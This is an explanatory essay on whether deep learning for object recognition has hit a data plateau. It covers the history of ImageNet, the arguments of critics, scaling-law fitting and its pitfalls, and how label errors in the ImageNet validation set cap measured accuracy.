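# Has Deep Learning for Object Recognition Reached a Data Plateau, and Does It Need a New Foundation?

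## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in a picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for both image classification, in which a program names what an image contains, and object detection, in which it also marks where each object is. Deep networks have been the best programs for classification since 2012 and for detection since about 2014. They learn these tasks from example images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

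Since about 2015, some researchers have argued that this approach is nearing its limit. They say that each further batch of images and computing power brings a smaller improvement, and that the field will eventually need a different foundation. This argument combines several claims that can be true or false independently. Judging them takes some background on how the networks learn and how researchers measure what they have learned.

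### How a network learns to name objects

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A deep network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters), adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each category on a fixed list, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

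The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. In each training step, the network processes a correctly labeled image, and the training program measures how far the scores are from that label. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many millions of repetitions the answers become useful, without anyone having specified what an ear or a wheel looks like.

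Most recognition networks of the 2010s were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so a dog in the corner triggers the same response as a dog in the middle. This design makes them tolerant to shifts in position, but they have to learn to tolerate odd camera angles and unusual backgrounds from examples, and much of the criticism starts there. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, compared a trained network to a dictionary of templates for image patterns, with small patterns in the lower layers and large ones higher up. If the comparison holds, a network should cope well with images that lie between its training examples and badly with those outside their range.

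### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building in 2007. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and paid online workers to check which photographs belonged in each category. By 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 of those categories and roughly 1.2 million training images. Its predecessor, the PASCAL VOC challenge, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

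The contest usually measured top-5 error. A program submits five guesses per image, and the image counts as an error if none matches the label. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things. Later work mostly reports top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the first guess is right. This measure is much stricter, so a top-5 error of 2% and a top-1 accuracy of 88% can describe systems of similar quality.

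Detection needs a more complicated score. A predicted box normally counts as correct if it has the right category and the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. A box of 20 by 20 pixels around an object of 10 by 10 pixels fails this test even if it contains the whole object, because the shared area is only a quarter of the total. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the program found. A program that reports only its surest detections gets high precision and low recall. Average precision (AP) combines the two measures by averaging precision over different levels of recall.

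The 2010 and 2011 winners used features that engineers designed by hand, such as counts of edge directions in small image patches. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods had stopped improving on this test. By 2014 nearly all entrants used convolutional networks, and Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point. The table combines their figures for 2010 to 2013 with later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

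| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Object recognition scores had stalled before 2012, and an old method with far more data and computing power ended the stall. Yuille and Liu point out that almost all the basic ideas behind the successful networks dated from the 1980s and 1990s and became practical only with large data sets and fast processors. So 2012 is not a clear precedent for ending a plateau with a new foundation.

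The human error rate on the same test is about 5.1%, estimated from 1,500 images. Early in 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result below that figure, 4.94%, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from difficulty with fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was on the list.

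### Three kinds of pretraining, and the linear probe

AlexNet was trained and tested on the same task. Later practice starts with a large-scale stage called pretraining, which produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features). The encoder is then used for many tasks. Yuille and Liu describe an early example. Deep networks at first failed at detection on PASCAL, presumably because that data set was too small to train them. Once researchers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the networks outperformed the best older detectors.

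The three kinds of pretraining differ in where the correct answers come from. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trace the history of each in *DINOv3*.

Supervised pretraining uses labels. After ImageNet it moved to larger collections such as JFT, a private Google data set with 300 million labelled images.

Weakly supervised pretraining uses text that already accompanies images on the web. An early version from 2016 trained a network to predict the words in an image's caption. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, became the dominant version. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that the features of a photograph are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This also allows zero-shot classification, in which the program chooses the class name closest to the image without using any labelled examples from the benchmark it is tested on.

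Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone. Some methods train the network to solve a puzzle whose answer is already in the picture, such as filling in a hidden region, restoring the colours or working out the relative position of two patches. Others train it to give matching features to different views of the same photograph. DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters, combines ideas from both.

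To compare encoders, researchers often use a linear probe. They keep the weights of the encoder *f* fixed and train only a simple classifier on top. For an image *x*, the probe gives category *k* the score *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ, where *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are learned. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum of the features, high accuracy means that the encoder has already separated the categories. Retraining the whole network for the task may give higher accuracy.

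Siméoni and colleagues report ImageNet linear-probe accuracies of 88.4% for DINOv3 and, for the two best weakly supervised encoders, 89.3% (Meta's Perception Encoder) and 89.1% (Google's SigLIP 2). Encoders trained in quite different ways therefore score within a point of each other. The researchers also mention in passing the "Imagenet accuracy plateau of recent years". Scores on this test have clearly converged, but that could be because the networks have stopped improving or because the test no longer measures their improvement.

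### Who made the claim, and what they wanted instead

The earliest careful version of the claim concerned the detectors that were standard before deep networks, which were sets of rigid templates that match patterns of edge directions. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) collected about ten times the usual training data for 11 PASCAL categories (81,075 objects against 6,167). Average precision appeared to level off at around ten templates per category and a hundred examples per template. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, it was still rising, but so slowly that even motorbikes, the category with the steepest curve, would have needed about 10¹² examples to reach 95%.

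Zhu and colleagues then changed the model but kept the edge features. Deformable part models describe an object as a set of parts that can move relative to one another, so many templates share the same parts and the model can assemble arrangements absent from the training set. On faces, rigid templates stopped at 76% with 900 training examples, while a part model reached 91% with fewer than 200. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of parts, because that model also learned from hand-marked facial landmarks; a part model without them reached 79%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the field needed better models to use big data, and they considered shared parts and compositionality (building objects out of reusable pieces) the most promising direction. They mentioned deep learning only as an alternative that might depend on data differently. Their curves therefore don't provide evidence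 about deep networks, though they suspected that the lesson about sharing parts would apply to them too.

Three years later, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that deep learning itself "may well be approaching a wall". Marcus opened with a remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer, that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Most of the paper's ten concerns are about language, reasoning and causation. Those that bear on vision are that networks need a lot of data, that altered images easily fool them, and that they perform poorly on inputs unlike their training examples. Marcus's main example of this last problem was a 1997 experiment in which small networks were trained, using only even numbers, to return the number they received. They failed on odd numbers, returning 14 when given 15, for example. Marcus also cited Hinton's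 worry that convolutional networks might need exponentially more labelled images, or exponentially more internal detectors, to handle new viewpoints.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, combine it with symbolic systems, which work with explicit variables and rules, and draw on research into how children learn. But it is hard to cite Marcus in support of the narrower claim that object recognition needs a new foundation. Marcus granted that deep learning does very well at sorting inputs into a limited set of categories when data are plentiful and the test resembles the training set, and ImageNet meets those conditions.

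Yuille and Liu are computer vision researchers, and their criticism bears more directly on object recognition. They described a detector whose average precision on a computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera angle, and a network that mistook a monkey for a person after someone pasted a guitar into the picture. They saw such failures as part of a general problem, which is that objects, viewpoints and surroundings combine in more ways than any data set can cover. They thought it highly unlikely that deep networks "in their current forms" could deal with this. They proposed adding compositional models, models that can generate the images they interpret, and causal knowledge of how a three-dimensional world produces pictures. They expected deep networks to be part of the solution, and they admitted that compositional models are hard to learn.

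Yuille's later position is milder. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, write that recent large models suggest there is a critical data set size beyond which algorithms for some visual tasks work on almost all real images. Their examples include outlining objects and estimating depth, so this does not settle the question for recognition. They still conjecture that structured three-dimensional models will be necessary, but now because people should be able to understand how a system fails and obtain guarantees about its performance, which is a different goal from higher accuracy.

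### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the case for a new foundation has five premises:

1. Gains from more data and computing power have become small.
2. The cause is the method and not the test.
3. Important failures remain that more data cannot affordably repair.
4. No change within deep learning repairs them.
5. Some other approach would.

The conclusion depends on all five, and each needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, researchers measure error at many training-set sizes and often fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The second requires proof that a higher score was possible. Zhu and colleagues showed this directly for their detectors with a rival model that did better on the same test. The third depends on what a solution would cost as well as whether one is possible, since a trillion training images of motorbikes would technically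 be a solution. The fifth requires a working rival that succeeds on ordinary photographs, not just a persuasive argument that one should exist.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because it covers every variant of deep learning, including those that nobody has tried yet. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter version of their paper published in The Gradient in 2019, Yuille and Liu observed that methods which reduce the need for labels had so far achieved less than supervised learning. That was a fair description in 2019, but it no longer held by 2025, when a self-supervised encoder scored within a point of the best weakly supervised ones on ImageNet.

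None of these critics established all five premises for deep networks. Zhu and colleagues came closest, but for a family of detectors that the field was already abandoning. Marcus, like Yuille and Liu, focused mainly on the last three premises and argued for them largely from examples and general principles.

### What would count as a new foundation

The fourth premise also depends on what counts as deep learning, and "new foundation" could mean almost any improvement. There are three levels of change. The mildest is to change only the data, training the same network with the same objective on images selected, balanced or generated for the purpose. The next is to keep the networks but change the training objective, as in the move from labels to captions or to images alone. The deepest is to change the representation or the learning rule, so that explicit parts, poses or three-dimensional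 shapes replace an unstructured list of features, or the system learns by a method other than backpropagation.

Only a change of representation or learning rule is clearly a new foundation, while better data clearly is not. Whether a new objective counts has been disputed since the original critics. Marcus noted that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of deep learning, saw unsupervised learning (the older and broader name for learning without labels) as a key way past supervised deep learning, which needs a lot of data. Marcus replied that unsupervised learning is compatible with deep learning and does not by itself fix the faults on the list, since the resulting systems still need a great deal of data and still lack explicit variables. On that view, a success for self-supervised training is another success for deep learning, but someone who mainly objected to the dependence on human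 labels could fairly call it a change of foundation. Changes of wiring are easier to classify. Transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly, have replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, but they still learn their features by backpropagation.

The critics proposed shared parts as a remedy in 2015, then symbols and causal three-dimensional models in 2018. All of these belong to the deepest level. If better data or a new objective repairs the failures they described, that counts against the fourth premise and does not support the fifth.

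## Diminishing returns, saturation and a plateau

The first of the critics' five premises, that more data now brings only small gains, is a claim about the shape of the curve that relates error to the amount of training data. The usual scaling law for this curve is

error = a · x⁻ᶜ + e

*x* is the amount of training data, and *e* is the irreducible error, which the fit predicts would remain even with unlimited data. The rest, a · x⁻ᶜ, is the excess error, which more data can reduce. *a* is the excess at *x* = 1 (one image or one million, depending on the unit), and *c* sets how fast the excess shrinks. Ten times as much data multiplies the excess by 10⁻ᶜ, which leaves a tenth of it if *c* = 1, about half if *c* = 0.3, and almost four fifths if *c* = 0.1. *x* can also be computing power or the number of parameters.

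Measured exponents are usually far below 1. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) cites theoretical work in which *c* is of the order of 1/*d* for a large enough network, where *d* is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. Photographs vary in many ways, so on this theory slow improvement is normal for image recognition.

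The curve can take three shapes. If *e* is zero, the error follows a pure power law and falls towards zero. Every tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the error, which gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. If *e* is above zero, every tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the excess over *e*, so the line bends and levels off towards *e*. Both shapes show diminishing returns, where each tenfold increase still reduces the error, but by less than the one before. The third shape is a true plateau, where the error stops falling although the test still leaves room for improvement. The formula cannot produce a true plateau, because more data always reduces the error slightly when *c* is positive.

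The formula also leaves out the beginning of real curves. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides them into a small-data region, where networks learn little, a power-law region, and an irreducible-error region, which it attributes partly to mislabelled examples. In that study, toy problems reached the last region but none of the real applications did.

### A worked example

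Suppose a network has an error rate of 30% after training on 1 million images and 20% after training on 10 million. Diminishing returns, saturation and a plateau are each consistent with these two results.

| Training images | Falling towards 10% | Falling towards zero | Plateau at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 million | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 million | 15% | 13.3% | 20% |
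| 1 billion | 12.5% | 8.9% | 20% |

The first curve has an irreducible error of 10% and *c* = 0.3, so the excess error halves at each step, from 20 percentage points to 10, 5 and 2.5. The second has no irreducible error and a *c* of about 0.18, so each step leaves two thirds of the previous error.

More measurements between 1 and 10 million images would hardly help to choose between these two, because they differ by at most about 0.35 percentage points over that range. A test on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, has a sampling error of about 0.2 points at this level, and two training runs of the same network also differ slightly.

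A third measurement further out helps, but less than one might hope. For three errors E₁, E₂ and E₃, each at ten times the data of the one before, the irreducible error is

e = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

With results of 30%, 20% and 15%, the formula gives the correct limit of 10%. A one-point error in the third result changes the method's predicted limit considerably. At 14%, the formula gives a limit of 5% and an exponent of 0.22, while at 16% it gives a limit of 13.3% and an exponent of 0.40.

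The choice between the two curves matters more the further they are extrapolated. Reaching 11% error would take about 300 million images if error falls towards zero, but more than 20 billion if it falls towards 10%.

On an accuracy chart the first curve also looks much flatter than it is. Its accuracies are 70, 80, 85 and 87.5%, and the next two steps would add 1.25 and about 0.6 points. Every step halves the excess error, but to anyone who takes 100% as the goal, the method seems to be nearing its limit too early. A linear horizontal axis makes the curve look even flatter, because the whole climb from 70 to 85% falls in the first tenth of the chart. The curve can't show whether the remaining 10% error comes from the network or from the test, for instance from wrong labels.

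### The 300-million-image study

In an early study, *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) found an apparent plateau when they trained AlexNet on up to 100 million Flickr photographs to predict the words users had attached to them. Performance kept rising well after the training set exceeded the size of ImageNet, then levelled out after about 50 million images.

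Two years later, a group at Google tried again with larger networks. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used Google's JFT collection of 300 million images, labelled with 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels from web signals, and about 20% of them were wrong. The group pretrained a 101-layer convolutional network (ResNet-101) on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then used each pretrained network as the starting point for an object detector.

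Detection performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, with no visible plateau. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, average precision was 34.3 after pretraining on ImageNet and 36.7 after pretraining on the 300 million images. On the older PASCAL test, it rose from 76.3 to 81.4. The number of images seems to have mattered more than the number of categories. Pretraining on 30 million images gave 31.2 on COCO when the images were limited to ImageNet's categories and 31.9 when they covered all 18,291.

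The full benefit required a bigger network. The gain over ImageNet pretraining was 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. Sun and colleagues therefore suspected the 2015 levelling-off came mainly from networks that were too small, though they also thought the Flickr photographs were less varied and had noisier labels.

When average precision grows with the logarithm of the data, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points. This isn't diminishing returns in the sense used here, although each additional image adds less than the one before. The growth can't continue forever, because average precision can't exceed 100. Four training sets, the largest 30 times the size of the smallest, are too few to distinguish a straight line from one that has just begun to bend.

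The design of the experiment could have overstated or understated the benefit of more data. Each network made four passes through its own subset, so the one with 300 million images also had thirty times as many training steps as the one with 10 million, and some of the benefit may have come from longer training. But the training settings came from experience with ImageNet, and the score was still rising when training ended after two months on 50 processors (35.0, 36.1 and 36.8 after 1.3, 2.6 and 4 passes). *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Gupta, 2017), Google's own summary of the work, called the results an underestimate of what data could do and proposed moving on to a billion images or more.

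### A curve that levels off at both ends

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) used 3 billion images and varied network size and training length as well as data. The networks had between 5 million and 2 billion parameters. The main test was a linear probe trained on ten labelled ImageNet photographs per category.

For each amount of computing power they looked at the best combination of network size and training length. Over more than two orders of magnitude the error of these best networks followed a power law, but at both ends it departed from the straight line. The group fitted

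error = a · (C + d)⁻ᶜ + e

where *C* is computing power and the other letters are adapted to match the formula above.

The levelling-off at low compute is harmless. A pure power law would give an infinite error at *C* = 0, but even a program that always names the most common category is sometimes right, so *d* shifts the curve to start at a finite error. At high compute, *e* means that even an unlimited network would make some errors on this test. Zhai and colleagues took this as support for the idea that ImageNet has its own performance ceiling. The fit alone can't establish that, because a limit of the networks would flatten the curve in the same way.

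In their experiments, a very small network, Ti/16, reached the same accuracy regardless of the size of its training set. A much larger one, L/16, did not get below 27% error when trained on 30 million images, even with further passes through the same set, but it reached 19% with the larger sets. The largest networks still improved when the set grew from 1 to 3 billion images.

So both networks stopped improving, Ti/16 because it had run out of capacity and L/16 because it had run out of unique images. Someone who had tested only one of them could have honestly reported a plateau, but the study's other results would have refuted it.

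### How a fit goes wrong

Scaling laws often rest on very few data points. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about language models. The papers that reported a number used between 4 and several hundred data points per fit, usually fewer than 50. Only 19 of the 51 papers came with analysis code. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the measured range a scaling law remains accurate. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example from medical imaging. It used five training-set sizes, from 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays, and warned that power laws often hold only over a narrow range.

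The ambiguity in the worked example occurs with real networks too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on Google's 300-million-image collection and tested it on ImageNet with ten examples per category. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost identical up to 500 million images seen. An exponent of 0.24 fit those points best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast of the error between 1 and 2 billion images seen. A steeper curve can pass through the same early points only if it has a higher irreducible error, so the 0.40 curve was the more pessimistic one, and the 0.24 curve predicted a lower error than the network reached.

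They recommend judging a formula by how well it predicts results that were not used to fit it. They also propose a formula with one more parameter, which describes the early part of the curve better and gave the best forecast in more than 70% of their 72 image-classification tasks.

Formulas other than the power law can also fit such data. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) compared four formulas, including a power law, a logarithm and an arctangent. When the formulas were fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, the power law's prediction error was more than seven times that of the arctangent. With half of ImageNet (600,000 images), all four predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 points. But their estimates of how many images it would take to reach that accuracy were off by 120,000 to 310,000, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small error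 in accuracy corresponds to a large error in the number of images. Each formula's errors were almost always in one direction, either too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the paper suggests using several formulas to put bounds on the number of images needed.

Much of the difficulty comes from *e*, the irreducible error. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that if *e* were known, a researcher could subtract it and would only have to fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. In practice, *e* has to be estimated from the same few points as the other parameters. Leaving *e* out is worse. In a set of language models that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyses, doing so changed the fitted exponent by a factor of nearly two.

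In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how far apart equally good fits can be. For four published sets of results, again from language models, they looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure returned. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same target differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits both within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore want researchers to report the whole band of near-best curves, and supply an algorithm to compute it.

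### The wrong bottleneck and the wrong measure

A statistically sound fit can still mislead about what limits performance. The flat lines of 2015 and of Ti/16 appeared because the networks were too small. A shortage of data can likewise hide the benefit of a larger network. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained networks on satellite images and found practically no benefit from enlarging them from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Data was the limit, because when they enlarged the training set from 5,000 to 1 million full satellite scenes, the error kept falling along a power law, with gains that shrank but did not stop.

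Repetition is harder to spot, because the number of images seen can grow while the number of unique images stays the same. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) varies these two numbers separately in image-only training on seven data sets. On some of them, a smaller random subset, which the network saw more often, gave better results than the full collection. On ImageNet, larger pools gave better results once training was long enough. A study that uses the same short training run for every data set size can therefore show a plateau only because the network had too little time to learn from the extra images.

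An apparent plateau can also depend on the choice of measure. Accuracy counts only whether the right category received the highest score. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.5 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "husky". After more training, "husky" rises to 0.45 and "wolf" stays at 0.5. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, falls from 1.61 to 0.80, but accuracy is unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate in this way while the underlying loss still improves.

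A levelling training loss is weak evidence of a plateau in recognition, especially with self-supervised encoders. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a study of encoders for satellite data, found that pretraining loss was a poor predictor of performance on later tasks and concluded that scaling laws in that field should be based on performance in the tasks themselves.

### Scaling laws with confidence intervals

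The most careful recent comparison in image recognition is by Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They trained CLIP and MaMMUT, a related method that learns to write captions as well as match them with images. The experiments covered 15 network configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion images seen. The group fitted its curves only to the runs that used less computing power, then predicted the results of the larger runs with 95% confidence intervals, once with irreducible error in the formula and once without. The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for the largest network of each kind, which used about five times as much computing power as the runs behind the fit.

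| Network | Predicted with irreducible error | Predicted without it | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.3% (76.1–78.4) | 80.6% (80.2–81.1) | 78.4% |
| MaMMUT ViT-H/14 | 79.7% (78.7–80.7) | 82.5% (82.2–82.8) | 79.4% |

The formula with irreducible error did better for both, so these curves do bend. Its prediction for CLIP was slightly too low. The measured accuracy was at the very top of the interval, and for two smaller CLIP networks it was above the interval. The formula without irreducible error had narrower intervals even though its predictions were off by two to three points, because confidence intervals of this kind are calculated as if the formula were correct and cover only the uncertainty in its parameters.

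A fitted "irreducible" error, *e*, describes a particular training recipe on a particular test, and a better recipe can lower it. In the same study, the fitted *e* for MaMMUT on ImageNet was 19.8% with a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps) and 7.6% with one that gradually fell, although the type of network, the images and the test were the same. The group later trained a MaMMUT network that reached 80.3% accuracy, an error of 19.7%, which is already slightly below the 19.8% limit.

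The curves of the two methods also cross. CLIP was better at small computing budgets and MaMMUT at large ones, and the crossover came at the same order of magnitude of compute on all three training sets. A small experiment therefore doesn't prove whether a proposed successor to today's networks would beat them in a large one. For a third method, CoCa, the intervals were too wide to say whether it would ever overtake CLIP.

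### What would count as a plateau

A flat stretch of curve is evidence of a plateau only if the experiment could have shown a gain. The number of unique images has to grow substantially, preferably tenfold or more, and the new images have to be of the same kind as the old ones, because better-chosen images can change the curve. The networks also have to grow, and train long enough to use the extra images. Otherwise the curve may flatten because the network can't make use of more data, as with Ti/16.

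The measurement must also be precise enough to detect the gain expected from the earlier part of the curve. In the worked example, going from 10 billion to 100 billion images lowers the error by about 0.6 points, and going to a trillion lowers it by another 0.3. With a test of 50,000 images, the uncertainty in the difference between two networks can be as large as 0.4 points. The test could then not distinguish the second gain from zero, even though the error is still falling. A result of "no significant improvement" means little unless the researchers state how large an improvement they could have missed.

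At that stage, a curve close to its irreducible error looks the same as a true plateau, and only the condition that the test leaves room for improvement distinguishes them. The best proof of that room is a rival system that scores higher on the same images, as the part-based face detector did in 2015. A careful check of the labels can also show how many of the counted errors are real mistakes by the system.

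By these standards, the 2015 Flickr result does not show a plateau, because larger networks kept improving with larger datasets, although those datasets came from a different source. The two Google studies do not show one either. Their largest networks were still improving at 300 million and at 3 billion images, and the strongest direct test for a plateau would have to start at that scale, as a later experiment with 100 billion images did.

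## When scores stop because the test is used up

ImageNet accuracy has barely moved since 2022. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) listed CoCa, a network pretrained on images and text, at 91.0% top-1 accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) still named EVA-02, a vision transformer, as the best classifier on this test, and measured its accuracy at 90.1% on the 625 categories studied. More than half of EVA-02's apparent errors come from the test, whose labels are often wrong or incomplete. This counts against the critics' second premise, that such a standstill is due to the method.

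### How labels put a ceiling on accuracy

Most of the faults come from how ImageNet was labelled. Online workers only checked whether each photograph matched the name used in the web search. They were not asked which of the 1,000 contest categories fitted best, or whether several did. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven annotators they had trained drew a box around every object from the category list that stands out at first sight.

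Some of the old labels are wrong. A photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", and a sidewinder is labelled as another snake that looks almost the same. Other pictures show several objects from the category list. One labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, so a program that correctly identifies the desk is marked wrong. Some categories are also near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". These problems also lead to inconsistent labels. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label from the one in the validation set.

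Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of all images show objects from more than one category. The original label names something visible in 43,964 of the 50,000 images, so a program that always named a real object could score at most 87.9%. In practice it would score lower, because in 15,279 of those images it would have to guess which of several objects the label refers to.

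EVA-02 scores higher than this faultless program could because its training images were labelled in the same way, and it has learned to reproduce the errors. We can calculate how often this helps its score from the figures of Kisel and colleagues. In their 625 categories, 2,972 images contain a listed object but not the one on the label. EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label for about 1,800 of these images (61%) and a correct answer for 28%.

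A simple formula shows what this does to progress. It leaves aside pictures with several objects:

measured error = (1 − w) · t + w · (1 − m)

*w* is the share of wrong labels, *t* is the network's error rate on correctly labelled images, and *m* is the share of wrong labels that the network reproduces. With *w* = 12%, *t* = 4% and *m* = 60%, the measured error is 8.3%. If a better network halves *t* to 2% and *m* stays the same, the measured error falls to 6.6%. But if the better network also reproduces fewer wrong labels, and *m* falls to 45%, the measured error rises slightly to 8.4% even though *t* has halved.

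Some networks gained much more than others when Volkov and colleagues switched from the old labels to the new ones and left out images that contain none of the listed objects. EVA-02 gained 0.05 points. The largest SigLIP 2 encoder, which learned from web captions, gained 2.3 points, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, gained 5.1. EVA-02's lead over SigLIP 2 shrank from 4.6 to 2.4 points, so almost half of that lead came from fitting the old labels.

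### How many of the remaining errors are real

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues made the first attempt to correct the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They let several networks propose categories for each image and asked human raters to accept or reject them. The accepted categories are called the ReaL labels, and a program gets credit for naming any of them. The group also showed raters the answers that still counted as mistakes. Clear mistakes became rarer as networks became more accurate, so the progress up to 2020 was genuine. But the raters judged a considerable share of these answers correct and others impossible to decide.

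Vasudevan and colleagues looked at the question in much more detail. They tested a network with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy on about 20,000 validation images for which experts had already listed the acceptable labels. A panel of five researchers then reviewed all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In one case the network had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car model and number-plate design.

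After the review, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct, unclear or caused by a bad label. Of the 378 real errors, nearly four fifths were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. The panel rated 155 as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the network mistook a piece of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Major errors affected less than 1% of the images.

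The panel then reviewed a second network, Greedy Soups, whose top-1 accuracy of 90.9% was only 1.4 points higher than the first network's. It made 249 real errors, of which about 89 were major. That was a third fewer real errors than the first network made, and about 40% fewer major ones.

Human performance doesn't prove that much room was left either. On a subset of 1,000 images, the best human labeller scored 97.4% against the reviewed labels and Greedy Soups scored 98.6%. On objects alone, excluding animals and other organisms, the human was still ahead, but only by 99.0% to 98.8%.

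Work from 2026 found similar proportions for newer networks. In the 625 categories of Kisel and colleagues, EVA-02 was wrong on 9.9% of images by the old labels, but on only 4.2% by both the old and the new labels. The other 57% of its apparent errors were acceptable answers or fell on images that had no correct answer. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 validation images that 66 different classifiers all got wrong. Any blind spot common to the method should appear in these images. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and a further 26% showed several listed objects. Only 11%, about 200 images, had a correct label and a single listed object that none of the 66 networks could name.

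The exact ceiling on scores is uncertain because estimates of the share of wrong labels vary. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first put the share at 6%, counting only errors among images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. The estimate rose to nearly 20% when experts also checked images the algorithm had not flagged. Animals are especially difficult to label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review with ecologists of 269 mostly wild-animal categories, which found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall and more than 90% were wrong in some categories.

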